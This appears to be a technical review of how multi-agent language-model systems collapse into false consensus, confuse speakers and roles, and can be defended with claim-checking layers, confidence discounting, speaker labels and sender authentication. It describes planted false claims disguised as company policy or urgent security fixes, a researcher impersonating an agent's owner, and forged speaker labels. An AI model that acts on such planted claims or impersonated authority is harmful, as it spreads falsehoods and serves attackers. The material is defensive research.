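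The isolated agents also lost 44% of the variance in their opinions on average, so agents that revise alone can converge too. A designer who wants independent opinions should therefore keep the agents' first answers rather than their revisions. The topics had no correct answers, so the experiment could not test whether accuracy fell.

Isolated agents cannot correct one another. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) compared one round of debate between two agents with the better agent working alone. Debate raised the accuracy score by 4.4 points on college-level questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but lowered it by 3.3 to 8.2 points on four other tests, which covered reading comprehension, hate speech and the stance of a text. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) suggests that exchange should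 help on tasks such as mathematics, where an agent with a correct step can present an argument that the others can check. A system can record the agents' first answers and still let them discuss the question afterwards.

### Different models and different sources

Models from different developers still share many errors, and a varied team may include weak members. *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (2026) shows that two weaker models can pull a majority vote below the accuracy of the strongest model, even if all three make independent errors. Suppose the strongest model is right with probability *p* and each of the others with probability *q*. Counting the cases in which at least two of the three are right shows that the vote does worse than the strongest model alone when

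*q*/(1 − *q*) < √(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

If the strongest of three models is right 90% of the time and the models' errors are independent, a majority vote is less accurate than that model alone whenever the other two are each right less than 75% of the time. If the other two are each right 70% of the time, the vote is right 86.8% of the time.

A designer can also look for variety within one model, as Zhu and colleagues did by selecting varied first answers for a debate. Choosing five answers out of ten raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. Final accuracy improved far less. Averaged over six tests, these debates beat a majority vote by about 0.7 percentage points with Qwen and 1 point with Llama, and each model's debates did worse than the vote on two of the six. The method also requires twice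 as many first answers.

An agent that reads a different file can supply facts the other agents lack. Using different models does not fill these gaps if they all read the same incomplete file. The agents must then combine what they know, and most models did this badly in Anthropic's test with facts divided among four agents.

### Making agents harder to persuade

One measure is to prompt agents not to give in to a majority during a discussion. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured the drawbacks of such prompts. They had 23 open models answer questions alone, then answer again after reading that four other models had all given a different answer. They defined resistance as the share of right answers a model kept when the others were wrong, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers it corrected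 when the others were right.

The table gives the change in percentage points compared with no special prompt:

| Method and questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, MMLU | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration, MMLU | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first, MMLU mathematics and physical sciences | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reasoning first, other MMLU subjects | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| Reasoning first, GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |

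Reflection, an existing method, lowered receptivity by nearly two points for each point it added to resistance. It therefore improves accuracy only if the agent is right and the others wrong at least 1.9 times as often as the agent is wrong and the others right. Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this loss of receptivity. It tells the model to favour neither side and to change its answer only for a reason it can name, but it lowered receptivity at a similar rate.

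Working through the question step by step improved both measures, but only in subjects where a model can derive the answer. The researchers separated these subjects from the rest after seeing the results, although an independent rater who knew only the criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. Hussain and Nielbo recommend that agents derive an answer before they see other agents' answers. Their experiment did not test that order, because the models could already see the others' answers while they reasoned.

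Adding a dissenter helped mainly when the dissenter was right. With one correct dissenter, models abandoned 15.3% of their correct MMLU answers, down from 22.8%. A "devil's advocate" who proposed a second wrong answer made no clear difference. The other agents' messages were scripted, so these figures may not apply to live discussions.

Another approach changes how an agent sees the others' arguments. In one of three methods that Fadel and colleagues tested, a program removed names, merged near-duplicate arguments and added a note that the number of arguments is not a reason. Each agent then answered twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and changed its position only if both answers moved the same way. The second method let agents reply privately as well as publicly, and the third told them to reason from their assigned role. The three methods preserved more variety than ordinary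 discussion in 65 to 84 of 108 runs, depending on the set of runs. But they mostly delayed the loss of half the variance by about one round, and none prevented it.

Removing authors' names may also make agents less likely to judge a claim by its author's group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models conformed more to a wrong majority when it was labeled as their own group and less when it was labeled as outsiders. A system could keep authors' names in its own records and show agents only the document behind each claim.

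### Weighting agents by their record

A system can also give more influence to agents that have been right before. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, gave each agent a memory of past debates, including which agents were right. In a new debate, a program finds similar past debates and marks another agent's answer as high or low confidence based on how that agent did in them. When the agents largely agree, the program looks for a wider variety of past debates, in case the majority is wrong again.

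The gain was largest when most of the first answers were wrong. On such economics questions, three copies of Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer 29.4% of the time with the memory and 17.7% in ordinary debate. Across all questions in four tests, accuracy was 60.7% with the memory, 57.1% with ordinary debate and 59.3% with a vote among one agent's repeated answers.

The method adds computation in every round and requires a way to tell whether past debates ended correctly. The tests used questions with known answers, which many real tasks do not have. Jin and colleagues warn that a memory full of mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus.

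### Tracking claims and sending them back

Weighting agents treats everything an agent writes as equally reliable. The layer that Xie and colleagues built judges each claim separately. It sits between the agents, intercepts every message, and keeps a graph that records each claim's source and time and which other claims support or contradict it. The layer handles a message in four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into claims small enough to check one at a time.
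2. A smaller model compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed. It marks the claim green if they imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
3. The layer deals with yellow claims according to its setting. The fast setting passes them on with an "uncertain" label. The balanced setting checks those from central agents, such as the one that writes the summary, and the strict setting checks them all. A check consults outside evidence and ends with the claim confirmed, rejected or still uncertain.
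4. If any claim is red, the layer holds back the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, it drops claims that are still red and passes on the rest.

Xie and colleagues call the last step "rollback". It undoes a claim before other agents can build on it.

They tested the layer in three frameworks, MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, by planting a false claim in a message. The claim appeared plainly, as company policy or as an urgent security fix. A run counted as infected if the falsehood reached the final product. The table averages the results:

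| Defence | Infection avoided | Usable and uninfected | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages (self-reflection) | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim layer, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Guard that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Guard that checks message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

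The two guards prevented most infections but seldom left a usable result. The claim layer prevented more infections and left a usable result more often, but it used more tokens. The strict setting used nearly twice as many tokens as the balanced one and prevented infection in only one more run in a hundred.

The token and time figures cover only runs that ended safely, which makes self-reflection look more efficient than it is. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, each safe result takes about 40,000 tokens with self-reflection and 24,000 with the fast setting. A user who can recognize and repeat a failed run would then need fewer tokens with the claim layer.

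Removing blocking and rollback weakened the strict version most. The layer still used about 35,000 tokens to split and check claims, but it avoided infection in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence, so detecting a falsehood helped very little if the message still went through. Without the screening and verification steps, the layer avoided infection in 14.4% of runs. Without splitting messages into claims, it did so in 40.0%, though results varied greatly from run to run.

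The layer worked less well in LangGraph. When the falsehood appeared as an urgent security fix, all three settings avoided infection in 76.7% of runs, so the extra checking in the slower settings did not help. When it appeared as company policy, the fast setting avoided infection in 58.3% of runs and the strict setting in 85.0%.

All these tests used planted falsehoods, and the layer checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. The results therefore don't show how well the layer would catch agents' own mistakes, or false claims that its knowledge base doesn't cover. The main results also don't include how many true claims it sent back.

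Another weakness of the design is that its rules make the layer treat a true claim as an error if it contradicts a false claim the layer has already confirmed. A mistake in the list of confirmed claims could then do more harm than an ordinary mistake in a chat, because the layer would block the correction.

### Pooling opinions with a discount

After the agents have answered, a program can combine their confidence into one figure. Elahi and colleagues tried one such method with 30 pairings of open models on five tests. Each agent answered alone, read the other's reasoning and answered again. The program first adjusted each model's confidence to match how often it had been right on examples with known answers. It then kept an agent's second answer only if the agent's confidence had risen by more than a set amount.

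To pool two confidence levels *c*₁ and *c*₂, the program converts each to log-odds, ℓ = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)). If the agents agree, the pooled log-odds are ℓ₁ + ℓ₂. If they disagree, the program chooses the more confident agent's answer and gives it log-odds of |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|.

Adding log-odds is correct for independent evidence. These agents had read each other's reasoning and tended to make some of the same errors, so the sum counted part of the evidence twice and the result was overconfident. Elahi and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the total by a discount *w*, which is greater than 0 and at most 1:

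- if the agents agree, pooled log-odds = *w*(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)
- if they disagree, pooled log-odds = *w*|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|

They chose *w* separately for each setting, using examples with known answers. It came out below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. Suppose one agent is 80% confident and the other 70%:

| | No discount | *w* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agree | 90% | 81% |
| Agents disagree | 63% | 59% |

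When the agents agree, their log-odds of 1.39 and 0.85 add up to 2.23. The discount reduces this to 1.45, or odds of about 4.3 to 1.

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The discount reduced it from 10.0 to 5.5 percentage points when the program estimated confidence from the probabilities of the model's words, and from 11.2 to 6.3 points when the models rated their own confidence. It changed none of the answers, because multiplying by a positive number cannot change which side is stronger. When a group is wrong, the discount lowers its confidence but does not correct its answer.

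Reporting the adjusted confidence of the better agent after debate gave an even smaller gap, about 3 points on average. Pooling, however, was better at ranking answers by reliability, so a user who sends the least certain answers to a human would catch more of the errors. Pooling the two agents' first answers, before any debate, did almost as well, with a median difference of 0.08 points on the ranking measure for word probabilities and 0.45 points for self-ratings. The paper's own table does not support its claim that pooling without debate is substantially less effective.

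A single discount is also a crude correction, because it shrinks the first agent's evidence along with the second's. If one agent is 90% sure and another agrees with 55% confidence, the pooled figure at *w* = 0.65 is 83%, so the second agent's weak support lowers confidence in the answer. For two exact copies that are each 70% confident, the same discount gives 75%, which is still too high. The right value is *w* = 0.5, which counts the two copies as one and gives 70%.

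Larger groups need a stronger discount. *PACE* (2026) gives the same formula for the effective number of answers as Kish's, and dividing that number by the size of the group gives a rough value for *w*:

*w* ≈ 1 / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For nine agents with a correlation of 0.44, *w* is about 0.22. This extension is only a rule of thumb, because Elahi and colleagues tested two agents and one round of debate. Their method also needs labeled examples, between 195 and 2,354 for each test. A discount fitted to one kind of question may not suit another.

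### Checking against evidence outside the group

An outside check can correct a mistake that every agent shares. It is more useful the more reliably it passes true claims and rejects false ones. Suppose a group is 70% likely to be right, and a checker passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A pass then raises the probability that the group is right to 92%. If the checker instead shares the group's mistakes and passes 80% of false claims, a pass raises the probability only to 73%. A checker that runs on the same model as the group and reads the same documents may well make the same mistakes.

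Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a document or running a tool would improve both resistance and receptivity, even when a model cannot derive the answer, but they have not tested this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. This can expose a faulty step, but it cannot reveal that a document is missing if the agents reason soundly from the documents they have.

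Jamshidi's system used outside checks on claims, reduced the influence of agents with a history of false claims, and switched off any agent whose rate of false claims exceeded a limit. The share of false claims fell from 11.8% to 7.2%, and factual accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%.

These other measures depend on the checker too. An agent's weight is

1 / (1 + *λH*),

where *H* is the share of its claims that the checker found false and *λ* sets how harsh the penalty is. With *λ* = 5, an agent with 20% false claims has half the normal weight. If the checker misses all of them, *H* is 0 and the agent keeps its full weight. When Jamshidi biased the checker towards accepting false claims, the defence still lowered their share from 16.4% to 9.2%. But with no interference, groups with the same defence made only 1.2% false claims.

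### Three agents review a contract

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo review an office-cleaning contract for a manager who wants to end it. Clause 12 of the main agreement requires 30 days' notice. An amendment in a separate file raises this to 90 days. Ada and Ben run on the same model and have only the main agreement. Cleo runs on a different model and has both files.

The agents first answer separately and cite their sources. Ada and Ben answer 30 days and cite clause 12, while Cleo answers 90 days and cites the amendment. A majority vote would return 30 days, which is wrong. Answering separately at least records the disagreement before Cleo can give in to the other two. Cleo runs on a different model, but that may not have mattered here, since Ada and Ben would probably have answered correctly if they had had the second file.

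During the discussion, the citations show that Ada and Ben rely on the same clause, so their agreement adds little. A claim-tracking layer could safely confirm that clause 12 requires 30 days' notice, but it should mark the claim that 30 days' notice is enough as uncertain until someone has checked for amendments. If it confirmed that second claim too early, it would mark Cleo's correct answer as a contradiction and send it back for rewriting.

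Suppose Ada is 80% confident, Ben 70% and Cleo 75%. If their opinions are pooled as independent, the probability of 30 days is 76%. If the program applies a discount of 0.65 to Ada and Ben's combined evidence, the probability falls to 59%. The lower figure gives the manager a reason to look further before sending the notice, though it doesn't show which answer is right.

The manager, or an agent with access to the full contract archive, can then open the amendment and check whether both sides signed it. Searching only the folder that Ada and Ben used would turn up clause 12 again and appear to confirm their answer. The check takes a few minutes, while a notice sent 60 days short could cost two months of fees. The check could also show that Cleo is wrong, because the 30-day answer is correct if the amendment is an unsigned draft.

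## Measures that keep speakers and roles apart

Information about who wrote a message can be lost at several points on its way to an agent. The chat platform records the sender, and the receiving agent's software controls whether the message gets through and how it is labeled in the context. The agent then has to reply in its own role. Researchers have tested speaker labels in the context and role declarations in replies. Stable sender IDs and filters that stop an agent from receiving its own messages are reasonable engineering measures, but the evidence for them comes from incidents rather than experiments.

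### A faulty chat and its repair

Suppose Ada misreads the office lease, which ends on 31 May, and posts that it ends on 31 March. Ben agrees without opening the lease. The office manager then asks how many colleagues have confirmed the date. The table shows what Ada's software puts into her context before she answers:

| Event | Faulty context | Repaired context |
|---|---|---|
| Ada posts the date | Assistant turn | Assistant turn |
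| The channel returns her post | User turn, no name | Nothing, because the software drops the copy |
| Ben agrees | User turn, no name | User turn, labeled "Ben, agent 02, replying to Ada" |
| The manager asks | User turn, no name | User turn, labeled "Office manager, human 07" |

In the faulty context, two unnamed messages support Ada's date, so she could answer that two colleagues have confirmed it. In the repaired context, she can see that one of the messages is her own and the other is a reply to it. This stops her from counting her own message as confirmation, but the date is still wrong, and neither version shows that Ben never opened the lease.

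### Sender IDs and returning messages

A platform should give each sender an ID that the sender cannot edit, because people can often change their display names. Shapira and colleagues warn that displayed identity "should not be conflated with verified authority". When a researcher used the name of the agent Ash's owner, Ash noticed the wrong user ID in one channel but not in a new one. Software that compared every sender's ID with the owner's would have caught the mismatch in both channels, regardless of what Ash remembered.

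If one agent can run in several sessions, as Flux could, an account ID does not show which session wrote a message. The posting software could show this by adding a session ID and a message ID.

With these IDs, the receiving software can drop any message that came from the agent's current session, since the context already contains it as the agent's own turn. It should keep messages from the agent's other sessions and label them, for example as "posted by your scheduled session at 09:00". Dropping every message from the agent's account would hide the results of scheduled tasks.

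Such a filter would still miss some copies. If Ben pastes Ada's post into his own message, the copy arrives under Ben's ID, so his software would have to mark the quotation with Ada's ID for the filter to catch it. A developer can easily check that a filter removes the right messages, but would need an experiment to find out how much confusion this prevents.

### Speaker labels in the context

Luo and Laban tested a way of labeling speakers in conversations between a client and an adviser. Their program stores the conversation once, as a list of speakers and what each wrote, without user or assistant tags. Before an agent replies, the program makes a copy for it that labels the agent's own messages SELF and its partner's messages PARTNER. The wording and order stay the same.

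For larger groups, they suggest either a separate partner label for each agent or a single label, OTHER, for everyone else. The single label would not fix the confusion in the lease chat, because Ada still could not tell Ben from the manager.

The researchers compared these labels with a standard history in nine pairings of three models. The ranges below cover the three models that played the adviser, and the rates come from human reviewers:

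| Client's model | Echoing with standard history | Echoing with SELF and PARTNER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57–82% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12–41% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9–33% | 0% |

The echoing rates of zero reported with the new labels may be slightly too low. A language model judge flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with these labels, and the reviewers rejected all of these cases. According to the paper's text, the reviewers read every conversation with the new labels, but a table caption suggests that they read only the flagged ones. If the caption is right, they could not have found any echoing that the judge missed. The judge probably did miss some, because with the standard history it reported less echoing than the reviewers did in eight of the nine pairings.

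Echoing still fell in eight of the nine pairings when counted by the judge alone, without the reviewers. When both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, the judge's figure fell from 76% to 7%.

The labels had a smaller effect on how well the client kept its persona. Luo and Laban asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motives before and during the conversation, then measured how far the meaning of its answers had shifted. The labels reduced this drift in eight of nine comparisons, by at most three quarters of a standard deviation. They had no reliable effect on DeepSeek's answers about motives.

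The study covered only two agents at a time, with fixed roles. The labels may also help less in a system that already separates an agent's own turns from its partner's, as the one in the Salesforce echoing experiments did.

The style of the label made little difference in the test by Yang and colleagues. Preventing forged labels probably matters more. Labels are ordinary text, so Ben could include a line in his message that looks like a new message from the manager. The software should write all labels itself and alter any text within a message that looks like a label. This is a sensible precaution, but Luo and Laban's experiment didn't test it because it had no forged labels.

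### Declaring a role in each reply

Besides labeling the messages an agent reads, developers can structure the replies it writes. Shekkizhar and colleagues required each reply to have two fields, a short description of the agent's role followed by the message. The software passed only the message to the partner. A hotel customer's agent might enter "customer's agent booking a room" in the first field and then write that it accepts the price. Since a model writes its output in order, it has just stated its role when it begins the message.

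With this format, echoing fell to about 9% across 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models in the three sales settings. The judge has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so about half of the remaining cases may be false alarms.

The paper's abstract reports echoing rates of 70% at peak and 9% with the format, but these figures come from different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, and the researchers did not test the format on Gemini models because those models failed when combining tools with structured output. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 seldom echoed even without the format, so most of the improvement must have come from models that echoed more, such as GPT-4o.

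The experiment also does not show whether declaring the role caused the improvement or whether any fixed format would have helped. Researchers could test this by replacing the role field with an irrelevant one, such as the date. Software could also compare the declared role with the assigned one, but this would not catch an agent that correctly declares itself a customer and then writes as if it were the hotel.

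Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried reminding agents of their roles every few turns, which disrupted the conversations. They report that the reminders often increased role confusion, but they give no rates. Their program added the role instruction to the end of the agent's latest reply in its history. In one example, a customer's agent then ended a message to the hotel with a similar reminder, "You are a customer agent," which was false for the hotel's agent. The customer's agent had already begun to write like hotel staff, and the program's reminder did not correct this.

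The reminder's position was probably part of the problem, since the edited reply gave the agent an example of its own writing to imitate. Reminders can also help, as when Leins and colleagues slowed the loss of a persona by repeating its description. Putting reminders in the system instructions seems safer than putting them in the agent's own turns, but a direct comparison would be needed to confirm this.

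### Authentication and attribution

Authentication is the software's check that a sender controls the identity it claims. Attribution is the model's task of crediting each message to the right sender. Either can fail without the other. Flux credited its own messages to a twin, even though they came from a correctly identified account. Doug and Mira knew which account had answered them but could not tell whether a thief was using it.

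Xu makes the same distinction for agents that share key-value caches. Binding a cache to its sender identifies the source to the system but not to the model that reads the cache, so Xu recommends tracking the source outside the model. When an agent must not confuse its partner's assignment with its own, Xu recommends a signed text message instead of a shared cache. In Qwen, disconnecting the partner's cache before asking any questions also removed nearly all misclaims, but the agent lost most of what it had learned about its partner's priority.

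Software should make any decision that depends only on identity. For example, it can require approval from the owner's verified account before an agent deletes the owner's files, so an agent that misreads a name cannot grant permission by mistake. But a permission check cannot help an agent judge how much another agent's agreement is worth, because that requires knowing who wrote each message.

### What protocols and standards specify

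Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for sending messages and tasks between agents. Its 2025 specification gives every message one of two roles, "user" or "agent". An agent that accepts tasks publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its identity, skills, address and authentication requirements.

According to Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a copy of the project's guidance for companies, the web connection that carries a message establishes identity, using existing standards such as OAuth. The messages themselves do not identify the user or client. Suppose an orchestrator receives replies from three remote agents, all with the role "agent". Its software can match each reply to its connection, but the verified identities reach the model only if the software copies the senders' names into the context.

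*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that version 1.0 of the protocol has exact rules for signing Agent Cards. The signature exposes any change to a signed card, such as a new address that would send tasks to an impostor. Ghumare notes that signing solves the problem of card integrity but not that of identity. The client must still decide whether to trust the organization that holds the signing key.

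According to A2A's security guidance, agents typically do not share internal memory. Agents that communicate without sharing it should therefore avoid the confusion that Xu found with shared caches.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is still at an early stage in setting standards for AI agents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) plans voluntary guidelines, work on open protocols, and research into authentication and identity for interactions between agents, but it does not prescribe an identity format.

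*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. The project would help software distinguish agents from humans, link each agent to the user it acts for, and record which agent took which action. It would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

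Much of the paper consists of questions for the public. One is whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, which would affect whether two sessions of Flux count as one agent or two. The paper also proposes tracking where prompts and data came from. This proposal is the closest to attribution, but its stated purpose is to support decisions about risk and policy. The paper does not cover how to show a model a speaker's name or how to check that the model uses it.

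Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper and describes the demonstration project as still planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and still invites more. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper uses "AI".) In a blog post based on the comments, NIST says that identity systems have had many of these problems for decades. That is true of weak authentication, but older identity systems did not have to deal with a language model that reads a correct name and still draws the wrong conclusion.

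### Testing attribution before use

A designer can test attribution by giving agents private information and asking them whose it is. Suppose Ada and Ben are choosing a new office. Ada's private card assigns her the priority of low rent, and Ben's assigns him a short commute. Both cards state that Cleo, who takes no part, wants natural light. Only Ben's card mentions a monthly parking fee of $200. After Ada and Ben have exchanged messages about their priorities and the costs, the designer asks Ada four questions:

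| Question | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How much is the parking fee? | $200 | Whether Ben's information reached Ada |
| Which priority were you assigned at the start? | Low rent | Whether she takes Ben's priority for her own |
| Which priority was Ben assigned? | Short commute | Whether she can credit it to Ben |
| Who wrote the fourth message? | Ada | Whether she recognizes her own post |

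The first three questions adapt Xu's design, and the fourth, about who wrote a particular message, is an addition. The designer should swap the two priorities in half of the runs. Otherwise, a model that favours low rent would seem to remember Ada's assignment. If the questions are multiple choice, the designer should also vary the order of each one's options.

The test also needs a baseline without any message from Ben, because guessing can be mistaken for a weak ability. In Xu's experiment, Llama got both assignments right 11.1% of the time, but it scored 12.6% by guessing when there was no link.

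A second control sends Ada a copy of her own card through the route that normally carries Ben's messages. If she wrongly reports that someone else has added information, her reports cannot be used as an alarm. Xu's models failed this control. In a group chat, the designer can switch off the filter, send Ada one of her own posts, and ask who wrote it.

A few successful runs don't show that an error rate is low. If Ada makes no mistakes in 60 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is still about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a mistake.

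The test conversations should be at least as long as real ones, because echoing began after seven turns on average. The designer should ask the questions in a separate copy of each conversation, since answering a question about its role may remind the agent of that role. The designer should also let Ada choose an office and check whether the choice fits her assigned priority, because an agent can describe its role correctly and still act on its partner's.
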